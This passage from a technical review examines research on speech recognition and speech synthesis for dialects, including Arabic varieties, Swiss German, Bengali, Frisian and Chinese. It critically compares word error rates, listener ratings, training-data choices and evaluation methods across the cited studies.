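These averages seem to include each model's results on dialects it was not trained on, which makes them higher than the error rates users would get from a model trained on their dialect. The researchers also did not standardise Arabic spelling before scoring. Djanibekov and colleagues did, and measured a WER of 27% to 66% for an untuned Whisper on dialects from the same corpus. The 84% is therefore weak evidence of what 13 hours of training can achieve.

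Fine-tuning on dialect also raised the models' WER on MSA from 46% to an average of 59%. The researchers drew their test clips at random from the same YouTube material, so clips from one video may be in both the training and test data.

Researchers disagree on whether to train on the standard variety first. Özyilmaz and colleagues found little benefit, and Bär and colleagues found that adding Standard German made their Swiss German results slightly worse. Djanibekov and colleagues found it essential when dialect data were scarce. With fewer than three hours of Egyptian training speech, the WER was 137% without fine-tuning on MSA first and 25% with it, counting a word as correct if it matched any of four transcripts. For SADA, with 418 hours of training speech, fine-tuning on MSA first made no difference.

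These differences come mostly from where each system started. Whisper could already transcribe MSA, and the Swiss team had 542 hours of transcribed dialect. ArTST had not been trained to transcribe speech, and three hours of data were too little to train it. Training on standard speech seems to help most when a model has not yet learned to transcribe.

### One model for all dialects, or one for each

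A separate model for each dialect can specialise, but the developer must know which dialect a speaker will use. One model for all dialects removes this requirement and can transfer what it learns from one dialect to another. Djanibekov and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 1,500 hours of speech in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and 11 dialects. The last column of the table is for a joint model that first predicts a dialect label and then writes the transcript.

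| Dialect | Hours of training speech | WER, separate models (%) | WER, joint model (%) | WER, joint model that predicts the dialect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwaiti | 4 | 46.2 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Palestinian | 6 | 53.5 | 46.2 | 44.5 |
| Moroccan | 9 | 56.6 | 57.5 | 49.1 |
| Iraqi | 17 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 30.8 |
| Egyptian | 175 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Syrian | 211 | 17.4 | 19.2 | 20.3 |
| Average of ten dialects and MSA | | 33.2 | 32.6 | 31.5 |

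Joint training narrowed the gap between the best and worst dialect from 39 points with separate models to 29 points with the joint model that predicts the dialect. Most dialects with under 20 hours of speech improved, but Egyptian, a well-resourced dialect, got about 10 points worse, which accounts for part of the narrowing.

The Syrian row provides little evidence about Syrian dialect, because the researchers inspected the Syrian test clips and found that all of them were in MSA, as the Syrian results in Arab Voices had suggested.

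Such labelling errors can make it better to let a model predict the dialect than to give it a label. When Djanibekov and colleagues supplied the label from the corpus instead of letting the model predict it, the average WER rose to 34.1%, worse than with no label. On Egyptian it reached 61%. In *How dialectal pretraining improves Arabic automatic speech recognition* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, Toyin explains that a model given the wrong dialect will make mistakes, while one that chooses for itself can recover. She adds that a country label can be too coarse even when correct, since speech in the United Arab Emirates differs from one emirate to another.

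Bär and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison for Swiss German, with 34 hours of speech from each of the seven regions in STT4SG-350 and the same test sentences for all. The table gives BLEU scores, where higher is better.

| Regions in the training speech | Valais speakers | Zurich speakers | All seven regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valais | 67.8 | 43.2 | 42.4 |
| Valais, Zurich, Central Switzerland, Grisons | 64.7 | 65.8 | 61.5 |
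| Zurich | 40.7 | 64.4 | 53.6 |
| Zurich, Central Switzerland, Grisons, Basel | 52.5 | 68.2 | 63.0 |
| All seven | 64.4 | 67.2 | 65.5 |

Recognition of Valais speakers, whose dialect is the most distant from the others, was best with a model trained only on Valais speech. The score for Zurich speakers rose by nearly 4 points when the training data also included three similar dialects, then fell by 1 point when the researchers added the remaining three. Bär and colleagues call this the curse of multidialectality. The effect is small, since training on all seven regions lowers the score for Valais speakers by 3.4 points but raises the average over all speakers by 23. The researchers trained each model only once, so differences of a point could come from chance in training.

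Adding small amounts of speech from other dialects improves recognition considerably. When the researchers added ten minutes from each of the other six regions to the Valais speech, the overall score rose from 42.4 to 48.8 and the score for Eastern Switzerland from 25.0 to 39.0, while the score for Valais fell by 2 points. A model trained on just ten minutes from each region scored zero, so these small samples are useful only as a supplement. When the budget for collecting speech is limited, an hour spread over the missing regions probably helps more than another hour from a region already covered.

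These models were tested on the corpus they were trained on, but Bär and colleagues also tried a larger model on several sources. Training on 542 hours from four collections instead of 239 hours of STT4SG-350 lowered the average WER over five tests from 21.2% to 19.1%. Three quarters of that gain came from speeches in the Bernese parliament, a source newly added to the training data. On the test set of a 2021 contest, which supplied no training speech, the WER fell from 22.9% to 21.4%.

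The Valais exception is consistent with Timmel and colleagues' finding that regional differences narrowed, because pooling can make recognition of a dialect slightly worse and still leave it close to the rest.

### Ten dialects of Bengali

Pooled training does not always narrow the gap, and Bengali is an example. For *Are ASR foundation models generalized enough to capture features of regional dialects*, Dipto, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected 78 hours of mostly spontaneous speech from ten regions of Bangladesh. They fine-tuned a Whisper model that had won a contest on standard Bengali. The table shows six of the regions.

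| Region | Training hours | Test vocabulary missing from a standard Bengali collection (%) | WER before fine-tuning (%) | WER after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangail | 4.9 | 23 | 49 | 36 |
| Narail | 6.9 | 43 | 76 | 62 |
| Habiganj | 4.3 | 54 | 79 | 65 |
| Sylhet | 13.6 | 50 | 87 | 75 |
| Chittagong | 6.6 | 63 | 93 | 85 |
| Kishoreganj | 7.7 | 47 | 92 | 86 |
| Average of all ten | | | 81 | 70 |

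The average error rate fell by 11 points, but the gap between the best and worst region grew from 44 points to 50. Errors fell by a quarter in Tangail, whose vocabulary is closest to the standard, but by only 7% in Kishoreganj. Sylhet's error rate was twice Tangail's, even though Sylhet had about three times as much training speech.

Fine-tuning taught the model some dialect vocabulary. In a small manual check of about 50 dialect words per region, the original model transcribed about 5% of the words correctly and the fine-tuned model 32%. Many of the original model's mistakes were standard words that sounded similar.

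Dipto and colleagues write that training dialect-specific models eases the problem, but their tables include only models trained on all ten dialects together, so their results don't show whether separate models would do better. In *RegSpeech12*, Hassan, Hossain and colleagues (2025) expanded the collection to 100 hours and twelve regions. They lean towards a single model because measurements of pitch, loudness and similar features did not separate the regions clearly, and they expect vocabulary to remain the main difficulty. They did not train a recogniser to check this.

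*BanglaTalk* (Hasan and Roy Dipta, 2025) describes a voice assistant that uses another model fine-tuned on the ten dialects. The model had a WER of 74.1% on the test portion of RegSpeech12, compared with 84.6% for a Whisper model trained on Bengali. About 4 points of the difference came from a language model of regional text, which the other recognisers did not use. Noise reduction, which developers often apply to phone recordings, made recognition slightly worse.

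The lowest error rate, 43.8%, was for Comilla, a region missing from the training data. Hasan and Roy Dipta take this as a sign that the model generalises to new dialects, but the Comilla recordings may be easier to recognise. RegSpeech12 was also developed from the collection they trained on, so some test clips from the ten shared regions may have been in the training data.

### Correcting transcripts with a language model

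Developers can leave the recogniser unchanged and use a large language model to correct its output. The recogniser supplies its most likely transcripts, often five, and the language model writes a new one from them, which may contain words that appear in none of the originals.

Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, tested whether language models can correct speech recognition errors in West Frisian, which has about 400,000 speakers in the Netherlands. Frisian is a separate language from Dutch, but like many dialects it has little training data. Since a language model may have memorised public test sentences, they also recorded four speakers reading 100 sentences written for the study and a storybook with no electronic version.

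| Method | WER on Common Voice (%) | WER on the new recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 13.5 | 21.1 |
| With a simple statistical language model | 12.1 | 19.2 |
| Best possible choice among the five transcripts | 9.6 | 18.0 |
| Corrected by Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on Frisian | 13.4 | 20.8 |
| Corrected by GPT-5.1 | 8.9 | 13.8 |

GPT-5.1 removed about a third of the errors in both tests, so memorised sentences cannot explain the gain. The new recordings also came from a different source than the recogniser's training data, and few methods have been tested that way. On those recordings, the correction improved 55% of the sentences and made 7.5% worse. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, hardly changed anything. Correction evidently depends on how well the language model knows the language, which is a problem for dialects that people seldom write.

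Correcting transcripts with a large language model tends to help most where the recogniser is weak. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered the word error rate of Microsoft's recogniser on one set of medical recordings from 27.4% to 23.9%. When Gemini corrected its own transcripts, which were already better, the rate rose from 10.2% to 12.9%. *Enhancing Arabic Dialectical Speech Recognition with Large Language Models* (Albeladi, 2026) found that GPT's corrections to Whisper's output brought larger gains on Egyptian and three dialects of the Arabian Peninsula than on Modern Standard Arabic, which would narrow the gap between dialects and the standard.

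Some of the narrowing could come with a loss of the dialect's own words and grammar. Hao and colleagues instructed the language model to correct errors according to proper Frisian grammar. With a dialect, a similar instruction could turn "she happy" into "she is happy", or add to the MSA replacements that Khaled and colleagues found in Lebanese transcripts. These changes would raise the WER against a dialect transcript but would barely affect Albeladi's other measure, similarity of meaning. A useful test would count how many correct dialect words the language model changes.

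### Training on synthetic dialect speech

If recordings are scarce, a speech synthesiser can produce more. *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (2026) describes a way to do this without any real dialect speech. A language model first rewrites a standard sentence in an imitation of the dialect. A synthetic voice trained on the standard variety then reads it aloud, and the recording becomes a training example with standard text as its label:

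standard text → pseudo-dialect text → synthetic speech, paired with standard text

A standard voice reading dialect text sounds like a non-native speaker of the dialect, but the speech contains dialect words and grammar, which the researchers expect to be useful in training. The words and grammar probably address the smaller part of the problem, since most recognition errors on dialects come from pronunciation. The speech gives a recogniser little information about how dialect speakers pronounce the words they share with everyone else.

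*Doing More with Less* (2026) tested synthetic speech as training data for recognizing Sudanese Arabic. A small model fine-tuned only on synthetic speech had a word error rate of 150%, and a medium-sized one 71.6%. Adding human-transcribed recordings lowered the medium model's rate to 67.4%. The best results came from a mixture that also included real recordings with automatic transcripts. The paper attributes the weak results to the synthetic speech, which lacked the varied sound of spontaneous Sudanese speech. Because the experiment covered only one dialect, it cannot show whether the method narrows differences in accuracy between dialects. The results suggest that synthetic speech will remain a supplement to real recordings in training until synthetic voices can speak the dialects.

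## How can a system speak a dialect that has no standard spelling?

A speech synthesiser learns from recordings paired with text, and a dialect without a standard spelling has little text to pair with recordings. Most users do not write in the dialect either, so the system has to translate as well as speak. Someone in Zurich who wants a message read aloud in Zurich German, for example, will usually type it in Standard German. In a 2026 comparison, listeners preferred a system that first translated the message into written Swiss German, even though Swiss German has no standard spelling.

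### Why changing the accent is not enough

Oberkircher, Alabi and colleagues (2026) recorded the dialect of Saarbrücken, in south-western Germany, for *Saar-Voice*. Speaking Standard German with a Saarbrücken accent would leave many words and endings wrong. For example, "a nice surprise" is *eine schöne Überraschung* in Standard German and *e scheeni Iwwerraschung* in the dialect, with a different article and adjective ending. A potato is a *Kartoffel* in Standard German and a *Grumbier* in Saarbrücken.

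People who write the dialect spell by ear, so the word for "newspaper" can appear as *Zeidung*, *Tseidung* or *Dsaidung*. A synthesiser has to learn from little data that all three stand for the same sounds.

Recording dialect text is also harder than recording standard text, because most dialect speakers seldom see dialect in print and read it poorly. Oberkircher and colleagues let their nine speakers repeat any sentence they were unsure of, and collected about six hours of speech. Much of the text came from books of dialect poetry, which may have affected the speakers' intonation.

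### One speaker and one spelling per dialect

*SwissDial* (Dogan-Schönberger, Mäder and Hofmann, 2021) avoided part of the spelling problem by having the same person write and read each dialect sentence. One person hired for each of eight regions translated Standard German sentences into their own dialect and then read the translations aloud. The sentences came from news articles and Wikipedia, and included some with words that differ between Swiss dialects. Speakers could skip sentences that would sound artificial in dialect and correct their translations during recording. The text therefore matches the audio, and each dialect has one writer's spelling.

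This produced 2.5 to 4.6 hours of clean speech per dialect, about 26 hours in all. Dogan-Schönberger and colleagues first trained a synthesiser on 16 hours of Standard German and then fine-tuned a copy on each dialect. Fifteen Swiss listeners gave the voices average scores between 2.9 and 4.1 out of 5, depending on the dialect. The researchers suspect that these differences reflect how well each amateur speaker controlled their voice.

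### Three routes from Standard German to dialect speech

Kakooee, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *Text vs. Phoneme Intermediates for Low-Resource Swiss German Text-to-Speech*, used SwissDial to compare three ways of turning Standard German text into Swiss German speech:

- **Direct:** the synthesiser takes in Standard German text and produces dialect speech.
- **Written dialect:** a translation model turns the Standard German into Swiss German text, which the synthesiser reads.
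- **Phonemes:** a translation model turns the Standard German into a string of symbols for the sounds of the dialect, which the synthesiser reads.

SwissDial already had the text for the first two routes. For the third, the researchers ran the recordings through a model that recognises individual sounds. The model's output had a space after every sound, so they asked a large language model to close the gaps within words, using the Swiss German text as a guide. On 100 examples that they had corrected by hand, 95% of the word boundaries it placed were right, and it found 94% of the true ones. The best alternative method found only 30% of them. The researchers used the same 100 examples to tune the prompts, so accuracy on other sentences may be lower. They checked only the spaces, not whether the symbols matched what the speaker said.

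They fine-tuned two synthesisers on each kind of input. SpeechT5 is a fairly small encoder-decoder model, and Orpheus is built on a large language model. Listeners rated the speech for overall naturalness and quality from 1 to 5. For closed-loop scoring, a version of Whisper fine-tuned on Swiss German transcribed the speech, and the transcript was compared with the original Standard German sentence.

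| Speech | SpeechT5: WER (%) | SpeechT5: listeners | Orpheus: WER (%) | Orpheus: listeners | Orpheus, half the data: WER (%) | Orpheus, half the data: listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 23.5 | 4.04 | 23.9 | 4.86 | | |
| Written dialect | 23.7 | 4.00 | 28.4 | 4.67 | 28.5 | 4.56 |
| Direct | 21.4 | 3.53 | 25.4 | 3.80 | 31.6 | 3.26 |
| Phonemes | 35.5 | 3.10 | 46.9 | 3.43 | 49.6 | 3.25 |

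With the full data, the word error rate favoured the direct route, while listeners clearly preferred the written dialect. Both measures put phonemes last.

### Why the recogniser and the listeners disagree

The closed-loop score is better when the speech stays close to the wording of the Standard German input. If the input contains "hatte" ("had"), a voice that correctly says "ha … gha" may raise the WER, because the recogniser can write "habe … gehabt" instead. A voice that pronounced "hatte" with a Swiss accent would add no errors, although the form does not exist in Swiss German.

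The scores for the real recordings support this explanation. Native speakers reading their own translations had a WER of 23.5%, and SpeechT5's direct route did slightly better, at 21.4%. A synthetic voice is unlikely to speak better Swiss German than the people it learned from, so it probably kept more of the Standard German wording than they did. Kakooee and colleagues give the same reason for the mismatch, but they did not count the dialect words in the output, and a two-point difference on about 300 clips is small.

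They also conclude that dialect-appropriate wording and preserved meaning mattered most to listeners. The test does not establish this, because listeners gave one combined rating for naturalness and quality. The direct route could also have scored lower because of unsteady pronunciation, since the model has to learn translation and speech at the same time.

The poor result for phonemes has a clearer explanation. Sound recognition, the joining of words and the translation from Standard German can each introduce mistakes, which the synthesiser then reads aloud. SpeechT5's vocabulary also lacked some of the phonetic symbols, so the researchers assigned them to rarely used entries. Orpheus did not need this workaround but still did worst with phonemes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well accurate phoneme strings would work.

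### Halving the training data

When the researchers trained Orpheus on half the data, the direct route's listener score fell by 0.54 points, compared with 0.11 for the written-dialect route and 0.18 for the phoneme route. The direct route's word error rate rose from 25.4% to 31.6%, while the written-dialect route's hardly changed. The written-dialect route was now ahead on both measures.

A likely reason is that the direct model has to learn both translation and pronunciation from the recordings. In the written-dialect route, a separate model translates the text, and the synthesiser only has to pronounce the result. But Kakooee and colleagues describe halving the data only for Orpheus. If the translation model still learned from all of SwissDial, the written-dialect route kept an advantage that a developer with half the data would not have.

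They also suggest that phonemes may be more competitive when data are scarce, because with half the data listeners rated the phoneme and direct routes about equally (3.25 and 3.26). The ratings were level because the direct route got worse. The phoneme route also got worse, and its word error rate was still 18 points higher than the direct route's.

### Panels of six and four

Kakooee and colleagues had six people rate the SpeechT5 clips and four rate the Orpheus clips, which gave about 120 ratings per average score for SpeechT5 and about 70 for Orpheus. In *Are we using enough listeners?*, Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015) recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 ratings per average score. They drew smaller and smaller groups of listeners from a large English listening test to see when the results became unstable.

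With so few people, one unusual listener can change a result. If one of four listeners rates a route two points lower than the others do, its average falls by half a point, which is about the gap between the direct and written-dialect routes with SpeechT5. The researchers report no statistical test, which *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) lists among the basic information a listening test should include.

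The six listeners gave the real recordings 4.04 and the four gave them 4.86, although both sets came from the same corpus. This difference between the panels undermines the researchers' conclusion that Orpheus sounds better than SpeechT5. On every route, Orpheus scored further below the real recordings its panel heard than SpeechT5 did: 0.19 points against 0.04 for written dialect, 1.06 against 0.51 for direct synthesis and 1.43 against 0.94 for phonemes. Its WER was also higher on every route. *TTSDS2* (2025) warns that listener scores from different studies cannot be compared, and the same caution applies to two panels within one study.

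The ranking of the routes is more reliable than their scores. Written dialect ranked first with both synthesisers and with both amounts of data. With Orpheus, it beat the direct route by 0.87 points on the full data and 1.30 on half, gaps too large for one unusual listener to explain. Its near-tie with real recordings on SpeechT5 is much less certain.

Larger panels would be needed to distinguish systems with similar ratings. In a test of synthetic voices in Indian languages, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) found that rankings became stable only with 100 to 200 raters, and even then small differences between neighbouring systems remained uncertain.

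The listeners' own dialect may also affect their ratings, and Kakooee and colleagues do not report it. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) compared how listeners rated English speakers who shared their accent and speakers who did not. For real recordings, listeners rated similarity of voice and accent higher when they shared the speaker's accent, but their ratings of naturalness did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that the listeners' dialect matters little in a test of naturalness, though Swiss dialects differ in words and grammar as well as accent.

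### Copying a voice into a dialect

Voice adaptation produces speech in a chosen dialect with a voice copied from a short recording. It needs training data from many speakers, and SwissDial has only eight. In *Voice Adaptation for Swiss German*, Stucki, Deriu and Cieliebak (2025) therefore built a much larger training set from podcasts, described in *SwissGPC v1.0*.

They started with about 5,400 hours of audio, mostly from the Swiss public broadcaster, and processed it without human transcription:

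1. One program removed silence and music and separated the speakers. The researchers cut the speech into clips of 2 to 15 seconds.
2. Whisper large-v3 transcribed each clip into Standard German.
3. A classifier assigned each speaker to one of seven dialect regions or to Standard German, based on sequences of sounds.

This left 4,979 hours, a third of which is Standard German. The remaining 3,300 hours or so of dialect speech is more than 100 times as much as in SwissDial. Only links to the podcasts are public, because the researchers have no right to distribute the audio.

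This route is direct because the models are trained on Standard German transcripts. The researchers fine-tuned XTTS-v2, an existing multilingual voice-cloning model, in three ways. The baseline learned from the 343 hours of prompted sentences in STT4SG-350. The second model learned from those sentences and the podcasts together, and the third was the second model trained further on the prompted sentences. Six native speakers rated the output. The table also gives the closed-loop WER, with Whisper large-v3 as the recogniser.

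| Texts | Training | WER (%) | Comparison with real speech (−3 to +3) | Similarity of voice (1 to 5) | Intelligibility (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 5–7 seconds | Prompted sentences | 39.1 | −0.80 | 3.10 | 4.17 |
| Short, 5–7 seconds | Both together | 75.1 | −0.55 | 3.39 | 3.85 |
| Short, 5–7 seconds | Both, then prompted sentences again | 32.8 | −0.52 | 3.24 | 4.51 |
| Long, 10–15 seconds | Prompted sentences | 24.6 | −0.94 | 2.98 | 3.96 |
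| Long, 10–15 seconds | Both together | 17.6 | −0.29 | 3.81 | 4.11 |
| Long, 10–15 seconds | Both, then prompted sentences again | 15.6 | −0.69 | 3.15 | 4.29 |

Stucki and colleagues report a comparison score of up to −0.28 in their summary and −0.29 in their detailed results. On this scale, 0 means that listeners found the synthetic speech as good as the reference recording, and −3 means much worse. An average of −0.29 would result if listeners rated 29 of every 100 clips one point worse than the reference and the rest equal to it, though the real ratings varied more than that. With 84 ratings, the margin of error is at least 0.16 either way. The voice was therefore a little worse than real speech, and the researchers' phrase "almost human quality" is a fair description of this one result.

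It applies only to the second model on long texts. On short texts, the same model scored −0.55, with a WER of 75%. Many podcast clips are exactly 15 seconds long, and the model had evidently not learned to read an isolated short sentence cleanly. The third model was easier to understand but sounded less like real speech on long texts, and no model was best at everything.

The score also does not measure whether the dialect is right. Stucki and colleagues did not ask the six listeners to judge the dialect, because people are unreliable at identifying dialects. Four of the listeners came from Eastern Switzerland and none from Valais, Basel, Grisons or Zurich. ChatGPT wrote the long texts, so no real recording of the same sentences existed, and the listeners presumably compared each clip with the same person saying something else.

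### Did the voice speak the right dialect?

Stucki and colleagues used their classifier for this instead. It assigned nearly all the synthetic speech to the intended region, except for the Zurich speech. On long texts, it recognised only 7% of the third model's Zurich speech as Zurich. The researchers attribute this to the classifier, which tends to confuse Zurich with neighbouring Central Switzerland.

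The synthetic voice may be partly responsible. *SwissGPC v1.0* describes a check on a real podcast with two hosts from Zurich and one from Eastern Switzerland. As expected, the classifier labelled nearly two thirds of the clips as Zurich and a third as Eastern Switzerland, so it can recognise at least some real Zurich speech. A model that learned from both regions may have produced speech that falls between the two.

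The good results for the other regions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same classifier had labelled the training podcasts. The model could have learned the features the classifier uses and missed others that a native speaker would notice.

The closed-loop WER gives another view of each region. These are the third model's results, in per cent:

| Region | Hours of podcast speech | WER, short texts | WER, long texts |
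|---|---|---|---|
| Standard German | 1,686 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| Zurich | 1,179 | 32.6 | 14.4 |
| Bern | 771 | 33.7 | 15.6 |
| Basel | 461 | 34.6 | 16.3 |
| Eastern Switzerland | 351 | 36.6 | 17.0 |
| Central Switzerland | 341 | 26.4 | 13.0 |
| Grisons | 151 | 37.7 | 17.4 |
| Valais | 39 | 50.4 | 28.4 |

Dialects with fewer podcast hours have higher error rates, except Central Swiss, which probably benefits from its similarity to the Zurich dialect. Some of the Valais errors come from the recogniser. An earlier version of Whisper had a word error rate 12 points higher on real Valais recordings than on Central Swiss ones. The difference is 24 points on the short synthetic texts, so the synthetic Valais speech is probably worse too.

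ZHAW's *Voice Adaptation in Your Dialect*, an article from the researchers' university, describes a demonstration on Swiss television in which the system copied a presenter's voice and read stories in the dialect of Sarganserland, in Eastern Switzerland. The voice fooled several of the presenter's colleagues, although the system had not mastered every nuance of the dialect. The colleagues could judge how closely it matched the presenter's voice, but not necessarily how well it spoke the dialect.

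Seven regions are also a coarse division, since Swiss dialects can differ from one village to the next. The University of Zurich's *SynthDiaSG* project, which runs from 2026 to 2029, aims to synthesise the speech of individual towns and villages. Its researchers plan to test whether laypeople and specialists can tell where the dialect in each synthetic recording comes from and whether they accept it as genuine.

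### Phonetic symbols for Chinese dialects

The same Chinese character can be pronounced differently in each dialect, and pinyin, the usual Latin spelling, records the Mandarin pronunciation. In *DiaMoE-TTS*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025) replaced both with the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which has one symbol for each speech sound in any language. They built a pronunciation dictionary for the dialects and used it to convert the text of existing speech collections into IPA.

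They then continued the training of F5-TTS, a synthesiser that already spoke Mandarin and English. To stop the dialects from blending into an average, they added a mixture of experts, a set of small networks that each specialise in certain dialects. If h is the model's internal representation of the IPA text, the experts add a correction to it:

h′ = h + MoE(h)

A gate sets how much each expert contributes, and training adds a small penalty when the gate picks the wrong dialect. To add a new dialect, the researchers freeze the main model and train only small added components on about three hours of speech, which they expand with copies altered in pitch and speed.

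In a separate test, they trained the same model on pinyin instead of IPA. A Mandarin recogniser measured the WER.

| Dialect | Listeners, pinyin | Listeners, IPA | WER, pinyin (%) | WER, IPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu | 1.23 | 2.22 | 93.3 | 49.0 |
| Xi'an | 1.04 | 3.15 | 93.0 | 33.0 |
| Zhengzhou | 1.16 | 2.98 | 90.7 | 29.6 |
| Shijiazhuang | 1.19 | 2.67 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

IPA did far better than pinyin, but the gap is suspiciously large. The pinyin version was close to unintelligible, with a listener score near 1 and a WER above 90%. A model that started out speaking good Mandarin should at least have produced understandable speech with the wrong accent, so the pinyin training may have gone wrong. The mixture of experts improved results for three of the four dialects and made them slightly worse for Chengdu.

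Chen and colleagues describe their system as almost comparable to commercial ones, but their results do not support this. In five of the six dialects where they could make the comparison, listeners rated their system between 0.9 and 1.8 points below the commercial average. On Xi'an speech, Microsoft's Edge voice scored 4.01 with a WER of 0.3%, while their system scored 3.15 with a WER of 33%. The WER was measured with a Mandarin recogniser, so Edge's very low figure may mean that its Xi'an speech is close to Mandarin. The same bias favoured the direct route in Swiss German. But listeners also preferred Edge, so this bias cannot fully explain its better results. Chen and colleagues do not state how many listeners took part.

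The main advantage of DiaMoE-TTS is that it needs little data. It learned from about 400 hours of dialect speech and 700 hours of Mandarin. According to Chen and colleagues, two competitors trained on far more, about 150,000 hours for CosyVoice2 and 3 million for Qwen-TTS. *PilotTTS* (2026) describes a Chinese system fine-tuned on about 16,000 hours of dialect speech, 40 times as much as DiaMoE-TTS used.

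PilotTTS also has a method for making a Mandarin speaker's voice speak a dialect. Before fine-tuning, the model tended to produce Mandarin speech in the same voice when given a dialect recording. The developers used this tendency to create three Mandarin clips for each dialect speaker. During fine-tuning, the model always had to produce dialect speech, but half the time its voice sample was one of these Mandarin clips. It therefore had to take the voice from the sample and the dialect from a separate label.

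Phonetic symbols helped in Chinese and hurt in Swiss German, probably because they came from different sources and replaced different kinds of text. Chen and colleagues took the symbols from a pronunciation dictionary, while Kakooee and colleagues produced them through a chain of automatic steps. Pinyin also gives a Chinese synthesiser the wrong pronunciation, whereas written Swiss German already records roughly how the dialect sounds. In SwissDial, each dialect has only one person's spelling, and the translation model learns to reproduce it, so the synthesiser never receives the variety of spellings that ordinary writers use. It would if users typed Swiss German themselves, but Kakooee and colleagues did not test that case.

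## Are some dialects synthesised worse than others?

Listeners rate synthetic speech lower in some dialects than in others, but the gaps are smaller than automatic scores suggest. In a 2026 test of Arabic voices, average pronunciation ratings ranged from 4.24 out of 5 for Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) to 3.46 for Moroccan. In closed-loop scoring, the recogniser made about five times as many errors on synthetic Moroccan as on synthetic MSA, but the ratio was about the same for recordings of real speakers.

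### Seven varieties of Arabic

In *Habibi*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) built an open synthesiser for Arabic dialects. They started from F5-TTS, the same Chinese and English model that DiaMoE-TTS extends. They trained it first on MSA and then on all 1,857 hours of their data, which covers MSA and at least 11 regional varieties. To generate speech, the user supplies a short voice sample with its transcript, and a label in the text sets the variety.

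For each variety, 10 to 20 paid native speakers rated clips from Habibi and from an early release of a commercial system, ElevenLabs' Eleven v3 (alpha), on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Variety | Training hours for Habibi | Pronunciation, Habibi | Pronunciation, ElevenLabs | Naturalness, Habibi | Naturalness, ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 922 | 4.24 | 4.12 | 4.04 | 4.20 |
| Iraqi | 71 | 4.21 | 3.97 | 4.18 | 3.94 |
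| Emirati | 112 | 4.06 | 4.01 | 3.72 | 3.89 |
| Egyptian | 62 | 3.92 | 4.21 | 3.68 | 3.99 |
| Algerian | 73 | 3.90 | 3.79 | 3.82 | 3.76 |
| Saudi | 249 | 3.58 | 3.70 | 3.51 | 3.45 |
| Moroccan | 82 | 3.46 | 3.41 | 3.33 | 3.45 |

Both systems average about 3.85 for pronunciation over the six dialects, and both score lowest on Saudi and Moroccan. These two dialects may be harder to synthesise, or their listeners may have been stricter, since each dialect had its own panel. Ratings of real recordings would have helped to settle this, but the listening test did not include any. Two panels can differ a lot, as they did in the Swiss German test.

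Training hours do not explain the ranking. Saudi has the most hours of any dialect and the second-lowest score, while Iraqi has fewer than a third as many and nearly matches MSA. The 82 Moroccan hours also overstate the amount of distinct speech, because 34 come from MGB-5, where the same recordings are counted more than once. Recording quality may matter more. Most of the Saudi hours come from SADA, the noisy broadcast corpus, and adding 66 hours of lower-quality Egyptian speech to 37 clean hours made the voice slightly worse. The Saudi label also covers three varieties, Najdi, Hijazi and Gulf, which the model may blend.

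Pooling may have slightly worsened synthesis of the two weakest dialects. The researchers also trained a separate model for each variety, and listeners rated the separate models' pronunciation above the pooled model's for Saudi (3.77 against 3.58) and Moroccan (3.52 against 3.46). The pooled model scored higher on the other five varieties.

The choice of voices makes the comparison with ElevenLabs less even. ElevenLabs limits how many custom voices a customer can upload, so the test used one voice per variety, or three for Saudi, and a dialect's score depends partly on the choice of speaker. For MSA, Egyptian and Moroccan, the researchers used popular voices from ElevenLabs' library. ElevenLabs had tuned these on more than 30 minutes of speech from each speaker, while Habibi had only a short sample, which may explain ElevenLabs' lead on Egyptian. The researchers used a language model to check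 that each library voice was dialectal, but the check used only transcripts, so it did not cover pronunciation.

Habibi's clearest advantage over ElevenLabs was in copying the speaker's voice. Listeners rated its clips closer to the original speaker in all seven varieties. For Algerian, Habibi scored 4.10 and ElevenLabs 2.48. The researchers suspect that ElevenLabs gives up some resemblance to sound more natural.

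### How much of the gap belongs to the recogniser

The Habibi team also ran closed-loop scoring on about 11,000 sentences for which they had real recordings. They used two recognisers, the largest LLM-based Omnilingual model and a recogniser trained for the variety in question. The table gives the word error rate (WER), in per cent, for real speech and for Habibi reading the same sentences.

| Variety | Real speech, general recogniser | Habibi, general recogniser | Real speech, dialect recogniser | Habibi, dialect recogniser |
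|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 11.4 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Emirati | 12.6 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 4.9 |
| Egyptian | 22.7 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 16.4 |
| Iraqi | 27.2 | 17.1 | 18.1 | 11.9 |
| Saudi | 28.4 | 14.0 | 19.9 | 11.1 |
| Algerian | 41.2 | 31.2 | 26.6 | 23.6 |
| Moroccan | 54.4 | 40.0 | 55.2 | 41.5 |

With the general recogniser, Habibi's Moroccan speech has a WER 32 points higher than its MSA speech, but real Moroccan speech has a WER 43 points higher than real MSA speech. Even a perfect imitation of the Moroccan speakers would therefore have scored badly, so much of Habibi's gap must come from the recogniser and from spelling differences. Some of it probably reflects worse synthesis, since listeners also ranked Moroccan last.

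Synthetic speech has a lower WER than real speech in every row. The researchers attribute this mainly to noise in the recordings, which the synthetic voice does not reproduce. A voice that reads carefully, or drifts towards MSA, would also be easier to transcribe.

Dialect-specific recognisers remove part of the distortion. On real Algerian speech, one lowered the WER from 41% to 27%, halving the gap to MSA, and others made about 30% fewer errors on Saudi speech and 34% fewer on Iraqi. The Moroccan recogniser, a public model fine-tuned by others, was no better than the general recogniser, so the researchers had no accurate automatic measure for the variety that most needed one.

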